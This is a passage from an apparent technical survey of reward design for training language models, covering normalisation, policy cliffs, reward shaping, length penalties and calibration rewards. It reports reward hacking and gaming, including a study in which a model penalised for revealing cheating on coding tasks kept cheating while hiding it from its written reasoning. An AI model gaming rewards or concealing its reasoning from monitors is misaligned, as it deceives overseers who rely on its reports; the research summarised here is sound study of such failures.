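The division also undoes some of the smoothing that a ramp provides. Suppose the bonus is 80, as in the previous section, and seven attempts in a group score 79 while one scores 80. The rewards are 0 and 80 under the step, and 78.67 and 80 under the 60-point ramp. Both schedules produce the same advantages, so training pushes the model equally hard to gain that last point. Halving a bonus also leaves the updates the same size if the bonus is the only thing that distinguishes the attempts.

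The ramp helps when attempts are more varied. If the eight scores run from 40 to 75, spaced 5 points apart, the step gives every attempt 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The ramp gives the best attempt an advantage of 1.53 and the worst −1.53, so training shifts the model toward higher-scoring attempts.

A rare failure can also have a large effect. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observes that as a model improves, most answers receive advantages close to zero, while the few remaining failures receive increasingly large negative ones. The group's size limits how large these can get. A single failure has an advantage of −2.65 in a group of eight and −7.94 in a group of 64. If a faulty test marks a correct answer as a failure, training pushes the model strongly away from that answer.

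A developer can avoid this amplification by subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. The reward difference of 0.001 then produces an advantage of less than 0.001. But the developer must then choose the scale of each reward carefully, because a task with large rewards will dominate one with small rewards.

### Learning to win an auction, then losing every time

The auction example in the first section showed how a learner can reach the winning side of a threshold and then end up back on the losing side. The experiments in *Zero Collapse* produced this result in a simulated advertising market. In each episode, a learner entered five auctions against a rival that always bid 5. It paid its bid whenever it won, but received the value of the advertising slots only at the end. Each slot was worth about 10, so the best policy was to bid just over 5 every time and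 earn close to 25 in total. A learner that lost all five auctions earned exactly 0.

The initial bids averaged 10 with a spread of 0.5, so the learner won almost every auction at first and roughly broke even. It could raise its profit by lowering its bids until they reached the threshold. Starting with winning bids was important because, with an ordinary random starting point, 17 of 18 runs of the simplest algorithm never earned anything.

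That algorithm, REINFORCE, scales its update for each action by the reward that followed, so a batch with only zero rewards produces no update. The experiments also used an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses bids and another (the critic) estimates the reward still to come. The actor learns from these estimates without waiting for the episode to end.

Each setting had three runs with different random seeds. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, all three REINFORCE runs improved briefly and then collapsed to near-zero reward. At 10⁻⁶, two collapsed and the third stayed low, and at 10⁻⁵ none reached a useful reward. The collapse was clearest with the actor-critic at 10⁻⁸, where all three runs improved substantially, then collapsed and never recovered. The actor-critic runs at 10⁻⁷ collapsed much earlier. Those at 10⁻⁹ were still learning slowly when the experiment ended, so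 it didn't show whether they would have collapsed later.

Kumar, Viqueira and Greenwald, who ran the experiments, tried three remedies. One limited how far the network's parameters could move in a single update. They divided the step by the size of the gradient, which capped the movement at √ε, where they chose ε. A small learning rate alone does not cap the movement, because a large gradient can still produce a large step.

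Another was to replace ReLU, the function that produces the network's output, with softplus. ReLU returns zero for any negative input, and its slope there is also zero, so learning can stall. Softplus is a smooth curve whose slope never quite reaches zero. The table shows how many runs averaged a reward of at least 5 over their last 100 rounds of training.

| Setting | REINFORCE | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
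| Fixed learning rate, ReLU output | 0 of 18 | 3 of 9 |
| Fixed learning rate, softplus output | 15 of 18 | 3 of 9 |
| Limited steps, ReLU output | 18 of 18 | 6 of 9 |
| Limited steps, softplus output | 17 of 18 | 4 of 9 |

The remedies clearly worked better for REINFORCE than for the actor-critic. With both remedies, five of the nine actor-critic runs improved and then collapsed. The rows can't be ranked precisely, because the runs with limited steps lasted twice as long and the step sizes differed between rows.

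The remaining remedy was a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward that the learner subtracts from the reward it received. With a positive baseline, a losing bid counts as worse than expected, so it pushes the policy away from that bid instead of contributing nothing. With a fixed learning rate and ReLU outputs, the runs ended the same way with or without a baseline. With softplus outputs, the baseline greatly reduced sudden drops in reward at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but could not prevent failure at 10⁻⁴. Once winning bids have almost disappeared from the samples, a baseline cannot indicate which way to change the bids.

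To find out why the actor-critic kept failing, the researchers examined one run shortly before it collapsed. The learner had won one slot, and two auctions remained. Losing the next auction would have left it with an expected future reward of about 10, mostly for the slot it already had. Winning with a bid just over 5 would have raised the final payment by 10, for a total of about 15 after the cost of the bid. The critic valued losing at about 0 and winning at about −5, because it had not learned that payment would arrive at the end and so counted the cost of winning but almost none of the benefit. These estimates pushed the actor to bid below the threshold, and smaller learning steps would only have delayed the collapse because they would still have gone in the wrong direction.

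The experiments show that the same threshold can cause a collapse with one learning algorithm but not with another. They never replaced the winning threshold with a gradual reward, so they cannot show how many of the failures a smoother reward would have prevented. The simulation was also very small, with tiny networks, and the diagnosis comes from one moment in one run.

### When a small change in reward changes the best policy

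So far the reward function has stayed fixed while the learner's policy changed. Developers also revise rewards, for example by retraining a reward model or changing a penalty, and they want small revisions to have small effects. Xu distinguishes two things that a revision might change: how much reward the best policy can get, and what that policy does.

The amount it can earn changes smoothly. If no single reward changes by more than δ, the value of any action, assuming the best choices afterwards, changes by at most

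δ / (1 − β),

where β is the discount factor. With β at 0.9, changing each reward by up to 0.01 can change these values by at most 0.1.

A small change in reward can completely change what the best policy does. Suppose answers A and B both earn 1, and the policy always gives A. If a revision raises the reward for B to 1.001, the best policy always gives B. The best achievable reward has risen by only 0.001, but every answer is different. Choosing at random between tied answers doesn't remove the jump. If ten answers tie and the policy picks each equally often, a tiny bonus for one of them moves 90 per cent of the probability to that answer.

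Xu proves that ties make such jumps possible for any finite number of tied actions, working backwards from values to rewards. He raises the value of one tied action by a small amount ε, then calculates the reward function that would produce the new values by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next. The resulting rewards differ from the original ones by at most ε(1 + β). Since ε can be arbitrarily small, so can the change in reward that breaks the tie.

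The theorem assumes a continuous reward function, and the jump comes from choosing the single best action. If the best action stays unique for all nearby reward functions, the policy changes continuously. In a one-step choice, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than the next best remains the best as long as every reward changes by less than 0.05.

This matters more often when several options are equally good. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* describes the jumps as sparse in control tasks, where most small changes in reward have little or no effect on the best policy. Xu expects more of them in language models, where such ties are common. Both views are plausible, since a robot in a corridor has fewer equally good options than a model writing an essay.

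The theorem is about the best possible policy, which training may never reach. With ordinary policy gradients, a reward advantage of 0.001 moves the model about a thousand times more slowly than an advantage of 1, so the model might not switch from A to B before training ends. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could remove that protection, because it gives the tiny difference a full-sized update. Group normalisation may therefore make policy cliffs matter more in practice, although this is an untested inference from the formulas.

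### Keeping some randomness in the policy

Entropy regularisation smooths the relationship between rewards and behaviour by rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and it is highest when every action is equally likely. The learner maximises its reward plus α times the entropy, where α, the temperature, sets the weight on entropy. The best policy then follows the softmax rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/α), where *Q* is the action's value.

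With two answers, if B is worth Δ more than A, the probability of choosing B is

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/α)).

| Temperature α | Chooses B when it leads by 0.001 | Chooses B when it leads by 0.1 | Average reward lost when B leads by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | Over 99.9% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 73.1% | 0.027 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 52.5% | 0.048 |

At a temperature of 0.1, a lead of 0.001 barely affects the choice, so the policy no longer switches suddenly from A to B. But it picks A 27 per cent of the time when B is clearly better. At a temperature of 0.01, it hardly ever makes that mistake, but it is more sensitive to tiny differences.

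Xu proves a general limit. If rewards change by at most δ, the share of probability that moves between actions in any situation is at most

δ / (2α(1 − β)).

For a single decision (β = 0) at a temperature of 0.1, a change of 0.001 can move at most 0.5 per cent of the probability. With β at 0.99, the limit rises to 50 per cent. A change of 0.002 then raises it to 100 per cent, so the limit no longer constrains the policy. The policy is still continuous, but over a long task it can change steeply enough to look like a jump, as with the squeezed ramp in the first section.

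Randomness is a particular problem in long texts. A model that picks a poor token once in a thousand choices will do so at least once in about 63 per cent of thousand-token answers. Xu notes that this may make the writing less decisive, or introduce fabricated details that the reward does not penalise properly. But randomness also keeps the model trying different answers, which makes it less likely that every attempt in a group will earn the same reward.

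Developers more often penalise a model for moving too far from the original, as measured by the KL divergence between the two policies. Xu describes this penalty as a tie-breaker because, among equally rewarded policies, it favours the one closest to the original. His formal proof covers only the entropy bonus.

### What the evidence from language models shows

Xu tested how sensitive behaviour is to the reward by training three versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The training combined prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each. The second version differed from the first only in a slight change to the safety reward model. The third kept the first version's reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences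 in results on safety and human-values tests that were unlike the training data.

The results are consistent with a policy cliff but are weak evidence for one. Xu does not say how large the modification to the reward model was, and reports no repeated runs with the same settings. Two models trained in the same way might also have differed, because training involves random sampling. The runs also used group normalisation with eight answers per prompt, which could have amplified small changes in reward. A better test would change the reward in several small, measured steps and train several models at each one. If there were a cliff, the models' behaviour would differ much more between two neighbouring steps than between repeated runs at the same step.

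Most of the other evidence in his paper comes from reinterpreting other people's experiments. In one, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on coding tasks. The model learned to pass more tests honestly, but when it did cheat, its reasoning almost never showed it. Xu sees this as a jump to a new strategy. The change could also have been gradual, and he acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown.

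He also discusses Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), who trained models to write reasoning of a requested length. They subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token above or below the target, and the models learned to follow the request. Xu presents the penalty as a useful tie-breaker between correct answers of different lengths. But missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer, so this is not a tiny change. Xu says that his theory still lacks systematic experimental testing.

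The theorem applies to schedule design even when no language model is involved, because the ramps in the previous section can produce the same kind of jump. Suppose each gamed point reduces an agent's payoff by 1.34. The 60-point ramp adds 1.33 per point, so the best policy is not to game at all. If the designer shortens the ramp to 59 points, it adds 1.36 per point, and an agent with an honest score of 40 does best by gaming 40 points to reach 80. Its payoff is then only about 0.6 higher than if it had not gamed.

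Both ramps are smooth and differ only slightly, yet the best behaviour goes from no gaming to as much gaming as possible. A smooth reward therefore does not guarantee that behaviour will change smoothly when the reward changes. The designer can reduce the risk by keeping the ramp well away from the tie. An 80-point ramp adds 1 to the reward for each point, so gaming would still not be worthwhile if the ramp were a point or two shorter.

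## Ways to smooth a reward without changing its goal

A smoothed reward keeps its goal if the policy that earned the most before the change still earns the most after it. Many attempts at smoothing don't meet this condition. For example, rewarding a learner for each test it passes, instead of only for passing every test, gives it more feedback but may also change which policy earns the most.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

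Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough estimate of how close that state is to the goal. Moving from *s* to *s′* then earns, on top of any ordinary reward,

F = βΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where β is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving back.

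Suppose an agent starts at A, passes through B and finishes at C, where it earns 10. The designer sets the potentials at 2 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. Without discounting (β = 1), the rewards are as follows.

| Move | Ordinary reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 |
| B to C | 10 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 |
| Whole path | 10 | −2 | 8 |

The potential of B is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does the potential of every intermediate state on a longer path. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change where it started. Every policy therefore loses the same 2 points, and their ranking stays the same. But the agent now earns 4 on each move instead of 10 at the end.

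*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists two conditions for the guarantee: the end state must have a potential of zero, even if it is the most valuable state, and the extra reward must use the same discount factor as the return. Suppose C is worth only 5 and the agent may also quit at B. If quitting leaves B's potential in place, the agent finishes with 4 by quitting and 3 by going on to C, so it quits. If quitting takes it to an end state with zero potential, it finishes with −2 by quitting, so it does better by going on to C.

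An ordinary progress bonus has no such penalty for going back. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 4 for each move from A to B, while C is still worth 10. With β at 0.9, an agent that goes straight to C gets 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. An agent that shuttles between A and B forever gets 4 on every second move, which is worth 4/(1 − 0.81), or about 21, so the best policy never reaches C.

If the extra reward is calculated from potentials with the same discount factor, moving from A to B adds 3.4 and moving back subtracts 4.2. Moving back and forth forever is worth −2 in total, while going straight to C is worth 7. The difference of 9 is the same as it would be with no extra reward.

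Real learners have found such loops. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), quotes the case of an agent learning to ride a bicycle that rode in circles to collect a bonus for progress. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known bugs to extra rewards that did not come from a potential. They also proved that no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged unless the designer knows more about the task.

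Some algorithms learn a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the return that will follow it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on such a learner's updates as starting it with different Q-values. The potential works like an initial guess, which experience can correct. A poor guess may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy.

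For the same reason, potential-based shaping does not remove an incentive cliff. An agent two points short of a bonus of 80 can work out that its total return is the bonus minus a constant, so it gains exactly as much as before by gaming those two points. Shaping helps a learner that has trouble finding the threshold, but it does not restrain a planner that knows where the threshold is.

### Potentials for language-model agents

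The designer has to supply the potential, and for a language model there is no obvious distance to measure. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, worked on agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. In ordinary training, the agent earns a reward only if its final answer is right. They took the potential after each turn to be the logarithm of the probability that a teacher model gives to the correct answers, based on everything the agent has found so far. The extra reward for turn *k* is

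Δₖ = α[Φ(Sₖ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)],

where Sₖ is the text up to the end of that turn and α sets the scale. If a search raises the teacher's probability of a correct answer from 1 to 10 per cent, the potential rises by about 2.3. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent, which the training process replaces with a newer copy every so often.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the average share of exactly correct answers across seven test sets from 37.3 to 41.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from questions that require combining several facts. On one set of such questions, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the score rose from 32.9 to 43.0 per cent. On TriviaQA, which has simpler questions, it rose only from 63.7 to 64.3 per cent. Scoring each turn with the teacher added about 12 per cent to the computation.

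The theorem guarantees that neither the scale α nor the choice of teacher changes which policy is best, but training may never reach that policy, and both choices had a large effect on the one it found. One 4-billion-parameter model trained with very large extra rewards did 3.4 per cent worse than when trained on final answers alone. Using a different model as the teacher hurt the 7-billion-parameter agent much more. With one such teacher, it scored 19.5 per cent lower than with ordinary training, and with another, 22.2 per cent lower.

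If GRPO compares only the total rewards of whole answers, potentials make no difference. Every answer to a question starts from the same state and loses the same constant, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. Xie and colleagues used PPO, a policy-gradient method with a critic that estimates the return from each point in the text. A perfect critic would subtract the constant too, so potentials presumably help by making the return easier for an imperfect critic to estimate.

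In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead estimated potentials from the agent's own attempts. When several attempts at a task reach the same observation, its potential is the average return that followed it. They tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and on WebShop, a simulated shop. In one example, the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. One failed attempt includes the useful step of opening the cabinet, but the agent then wanders off. In another, it repeats a command that achieves nothing. Ordinary training scores both actions equally low because both attempts failed, whereas the potentials give more credit to opening the cabinet.

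With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method completed 93.0 per cent of familiar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.2 per cent for GiGPO, the method it builds on. On unfamiliar tasks it completed 88.7 per cent, while a rival method completed 90.2 per cent. The improvement depended on giving the potentials less weight on tasks that the agent usually completed. With a constant weight, the score on familiar tasks was 87.6 per cent, lower than the 89.7 per cent from the same system without potentials.

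Zheng and colleagues standardise the differences in potential and use them as a separate training signal. They acknowledge that this loses the guarantee. Their method also needs some successes to learn from. If every attempt at a task fails, all the averages are zero, apart from any penalties for invalid commands, and the potentials add nothing.

A guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy is little help to a designer who has no good potential. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this guarantee for agents that work over a fixed number of steps, but its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the final result. One alternative is to have a language model write a program that computes a detailed reward, as Text2Reward and Eureka do. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that such rewards lack the guarantee and can change the best policy when the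 language model misdescribes the task.

### Partial credit for partial results

Partial credit is easier to set up because the designer only has to score the result. But the agent keeps what it earns for an incomplete result, so partial credit can change which policy is best.

Suppose a model can write a program in two ways, and the program is scored on ten tests. The ambitious version has a 50 per cent chance of passing all ten and otherwise passes none. The cautious version always passes eight. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the ambitious version earns 0.5 on average and the cautious version earns 0. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the ambitious version still averages 0.5 but the cautious version earns 0.8, so the reward now favours the cautious version.

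A designer can limit the damage by keeping the original reward and adding a smaller amount of partial credit:

R = (1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0) + λ × (share of tests passed).

The ambitious version now earns 0.5 + 0.5λ and the cautious one 0.8λ, so the ambitious version still earns more if λ is below about 1.67. That limit depends on the two versions' success rates, which the designer may not know before training. If the model can write a perfect program every time, any positive λ is safe, since a perfect program earns the most under both parts of the reward.

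Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, compared a hard reward, a continuous reward and two mixtures of them for training a model to solve school mathematics problems. The model was Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), and the problems came from GSM8K. The hard reward gave 1 for the exact answer, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The continuous reward combined how close the answer was to the correct one, how predictable the text was to the model, whether the reasoning contained signs of working, and whether the reasoning agreed with the answer.

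The hybrids moved gradually from one reward to the other. In the version that began with the continuous reward, the weight on the hard reward at training step *t* was

w(t) = (t − 50)/100 between steps 50 and 150,

with a weight of 0 before that and 1 afterwards. This schedule is attractive in principle because the last 50 of the 200 steps use the original reward. The other hybrid ran in the opposite direction.

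| Reward | Correct answers on 100 held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Hard | 40% |
| Continuous | 28% |
| Continuous, then hard | 33% |
| Hard, then continuous | 33% |

According to the abstract, training is faster and more stable with the hybrids than with either pure reward, but the paper's results do not support the claim about stability. On the paper's own stability measure, the hybrids scored 0.755 and 0.904, while the continuous reward scored 0.911.

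This was a small experiment with one random seed per reward, so the gap of 12 problems in 100 could be partly due to chance. The experiment also changed much more about the reward than its smoothness. During training with the continuous reward, the model quickly improved on the easier parts, such as predictable text, but made little progress on correctness. The measure of closeness is also questionable for arithmetic. Its main term is e^(−ε), where ε is the error relative to the right answer. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 90 gets about 0.90 on that term, even though the mistake behind it may be serious. Partial credit guides a learner well only if results with higher partial scores are closer to a complete solution.

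Xie and colleagues saw a similar problem in their search agents. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 29.5 per cent of questions exactly when it received rule-based rewards for using the search tool correctly, compared with 37.3 per cent when only the final answer was rewarded. Rewards for intermediate steps can therefore do worse than no intermediate rewards, even in a setting where potential-based rewards do better.

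### Penalties that start before the limit

Penalties can have cliffs too. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training language models to solve mathematical problems with long written reasoning. Training has to cut responses off at some maximum length, and the usual practice was to penalize any response that hit the limit, even if its reasoning up to then was sound. The researchers argued that this confused the model about whether its reasoning was valid.

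They introduced a penalty that begins before the limit. For a response of *n* tokens, it is

- 0 up to 16,384 tokens
- −(n − 16,384)/4,096 from there to the limit of 20,480 tokens.

The penalty is added to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A correct response of 18,432 tokens is halfway along the ramp, so its penalty is −0.5 and it earns 0.5.

With the ramp, the reward still drops at the limit. A correct response that finishes just in time earns almost 0, while a response cut off before its answer counts as wrong and earns −2. This difference of 2 is the same as between a right and a wrong answer of equal length. But the ramp gives the model a reason to be brief well before the limit, because every 100 tokens on it reduce the reward by about 0.024.

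The researchers tested the system on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, adding one technique at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model. The baseline scored 30 per cent. Ignoring overlong responses in training raised the score to 36, and encouraging more varied answers raised it to 38. Adding the ramped penalty brought it to 41, and two further changes brought it to 50. The ramp therefore added 3 points to a system that had already stopped punishing overlong responses. The experiment did not compare the ramp directly with the flat penalty, and the ramp's measured gain might have been larger or smaller if the techniques had been added in a different order.

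Later evidence is mixed. *VL Norm* (2025), which proposes a competing way to handle long responses, tried both of DAPO's length methods on a 3-billion-parameter model solving number puzzles and found that neither helped. Ignoring overlong responses produced the longest answers, and the ramped penalty produced the shortest, which limited how much the model explored. *ReSPO* (2026) still uses a ramped penalty in its experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model. The penalty starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at the response limit.

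A ramped length penalty changes the goal by design. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of problems with 12,000-token responses and 80 per cent with 19,000-token responses. Without a length penalty, its average reward is 0.2 for the short responses and 0.6 for the long ones. DAPO's penalty reduces the reward for the long responses by 0.64, to −0.04, so the model earns a higher reward by stopping early and solving fewer problems. A designer therefore needs to know how long a good answer needs to be, and to start the ramp beyond that length.

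### Rewards that flatten at the top

A reward model can give a response a very high score because the response is excellent or because it exploits an error in the reward model. If the reward keeps rising with the score, training keeps pushing towards such errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a bounded reward to limit this. It compares the score *r* of a response with the score of a reference response to the same prompt:

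R = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))).

This S-shaped curve is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens towards 1. Raising a response's score from level with the reference to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from four points above to five adds only 0.01. The reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. The paper averages this reward over several references to make it steadier.

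The curve always rises, so the highest-scoring response to a prompt still earns the most. But bounding the reward deliberately changes how the model should trade score against other training objectives. If training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, the last few points of score may no longer be worth that penalty.

The curve also changes how much the reward favours risk. Suppose one response always scores 2 points above the reference, while another is equally likely to score 0 or 6 points above it. The risky response has the higher average score, but its average reward is 0.75, compared with 0.88 for the safe one. Below the reference, the curve bends the other way and favours risk. A response that always scores 2 points below the reference gets a reward of 0.12, while one that is equally likely to score 4 points below or match the reference gets an average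 reward of 0.26.

The flat top protects less under GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn even a reward difference of 0.01 back into a full-sized update. The method also assumes that the reward model is most reliable near the reference, so a poor choice of reference can flatten the reward where real improvement is still possible.

### Making it worthwhile to admit uncertainty

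Right-or-wrong grading encourages a model to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

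The paper proposes a penalty for errors, with its size stated in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence that the designer requires. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 at a required confidence of 50 per cent, 3 at 75 per cent and 9 at 90 per cent. (The paper prints 2 for the 75 per cent case, but its formula gives 3.) Some examinations for people have used similar penalties, including India's entrance tests for engineering courses.

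This rule creates a sharp change in behaviour without an incentive cliff. A model with 74 per cent confidence should abstain and one with 76 per cent should answer, but the expected reward for the better choice rises only from 0 to 0.04. A model that slightly misjudges its confidence near the threshold therefore loses very little. However, a user who sees an answer cannot tell whether the model was 76 or 99 per cent sure of it.

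To get that information, a designer can ask for a confidence *q* along with each answer and grade it with the Brier score. This subtracts (q − a)² from the reward, where *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the average loss is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model cannot change the second term once it has chosen its answer, so it does best by reporting *q* = *p*. Overstating its confidence by 10 percentage points lowers its expected reward by 0.01, and overstating it by 30 points lowers it by 0.09. A scoring rule that makes an honest report the best one is called a *proper scoring rule*.

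*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how the two approaches are connected. It begins with a rescaled version of the threshold rule, in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. The model states its confidence *q*, and the rule counts its answer only if *q* is at least *t*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a correct answer 2q − q² and a wrong one −q². This is exactly the reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty:

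R = a − (q − a)².

The smooth rule is an average of many sharp rules, each with a different threshold. A designer who does not know how much confidence users will require can use this average instead of choosing one threshold.

The table compares the average rewards under the three rules. In the last column, the model reports its confidence honestly, so its average reward is p².

| Chance of being right | Answering, right-or-wrong grading | Answering, penalty of 3 for errors | Answering, correctness minus Brier penalty |
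|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| 74% | 0.74 | −0.04 | 0.55 |
| 76% | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with this combined reward. They prove that a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because its expected reward, p², rises with *p*. A model therefore gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence, even though that report would be perfectly accurate.

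The proof does not extend to every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalises a confident error without limit. When it is added to the reward for correctness, an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. By this arithmetic, a model would earn more by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

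Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. One training set was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For their main measure, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and took the average gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers.

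| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Confidence gap on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other test sets | Confidence gap on six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the gap on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement only partly carried over to other kinds of question, where stated confidence was still off by 0.21 on average. A second model trained to judge the first one's answers also did well, with a gap of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit without changing the reward, but would have to run two models.

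Before reinforcement learning in the mathematics experiment, the researchers also tried showing the model examples of how to reason about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell significantly. They suspect the model forgot some of what it knew while learning from the examples.

Only potential-based shaping has been proved to keep the best policy the same across a whole task. The theorem about the combined reward covers only the choice of answer to a single question, but a model must divide limited capacity among many questions. Suppose training could produce either a model that is right half the time on each of two questions, or one that is right 90 per cent of the time on the first and never on the second. Rewarding correctness alone favours the first model, by 1.0 to 0.9, but the combined reward favours the second, by 0.81 to 0.50.

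The threshold rule can also stall training if the required confidence is too high for a model early in training. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time loses 6 points per answer on average, so it quickly learns to abstain. Once it abstains on every attempt, all its rewards are equal and GRPO has no signal to train on. A designer could avoid this by starting with a low threshold and raising it as the model improves. Both rules require a reliable grader during training, because one that accepts wrong answers teaches the model to be confident in them.

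## When steps work better than slopes

A step has an advantage over a slope when small differences in the score mean little, because it ignores any difference that doesn't cross its threshold. A slope rewards every difference, including those that come from measurement error.

### Scores that separate equally good answers

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Discretizing Reward Models* with a prompt that asks for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Several answers are equally correct because the tournament has several events. The table shows how Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, scored seven answers.

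| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes (men's singles) | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes (women's doubles) | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes (women's doubles) | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes (men's doubles) | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes (men's doubles) | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same final as partners, yet their scores differ by 6.5. Farah is a correct answer but scores below Sock, a wrong one. Training on these scores would teach a model to prefer Djokovic to Farah without improving its answers.

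Viswanathan and colleagues measure a reward model in two ways, using a tolerance ε below which a difference in score counts as a tie:

- *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two responses scores more than ε above the worse one.
- *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other.

With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent on the Wimbledon prompt but a specificity of 25 per cent. Most benchmarks for reward models hardly measure low specificity, or oversensitivity, because they assume that one response is always better than the others.

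A reward model can be oversensitive even if it never ranks a worse response above a better one. Suppose responses fall into distinct grades of quality, one unit of reward apart, and errors shift each score by less than half a unit. Scores from different grades never overlap, but two responses of the same grade almost never get the same score. If scores within a tolerance ε count as equal, discriminative ability between neighbouring grades is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Raising the tolerance improves specificity but lowers discriminative ability, and their average never exceeds 5/6. A threshold halfway between the grades raises both to 100 per cent.

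A badly placed threshold can do more harm than rewarding the raw score directly. If the threshold runs through the middle of a grade, half of all pairs of equally good responses fall on opposite sides of it. The rewards in those pairs differ by a full unit, while the raw scores would have differed by only half a unit on average.

### Finding the ties

The designer does not know where the grades lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's own uncertainty. They score each response four times with a random 2 per cent of the network's units switched off. The spread of those scores gives an uncertainty σ for each response. Treating the errors as normally distributed, they calculate the probability that two responses *i* and *j* differ by less than a chosen amount Δ:

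P = Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s)

Here *d* is the difference between the two scores and s = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²). The algorithm then forms clusters in which every pair has a probability above a chosen level. The lowest-scoring cluster gets the lowest whole-number reward, and each higher cluster gets one more than the cluster below it.

For Skywork V1, the paper sets Δ at 10 and the required probability at 0.8. Suppose each score has an uncertainty of 3. Two responses that score 3 points apart have a probability of 0.95, so they can share a cluster. At 8 points apart the probability falls to 0.68, which is too low. On the Wimbledon prompt, Farah and Sock would probably tie, so the reward would no longer favour the wrong answer. But Djokovic and Farah are 18 points apart and would still receive different rewards, because clustering removes only small errors.

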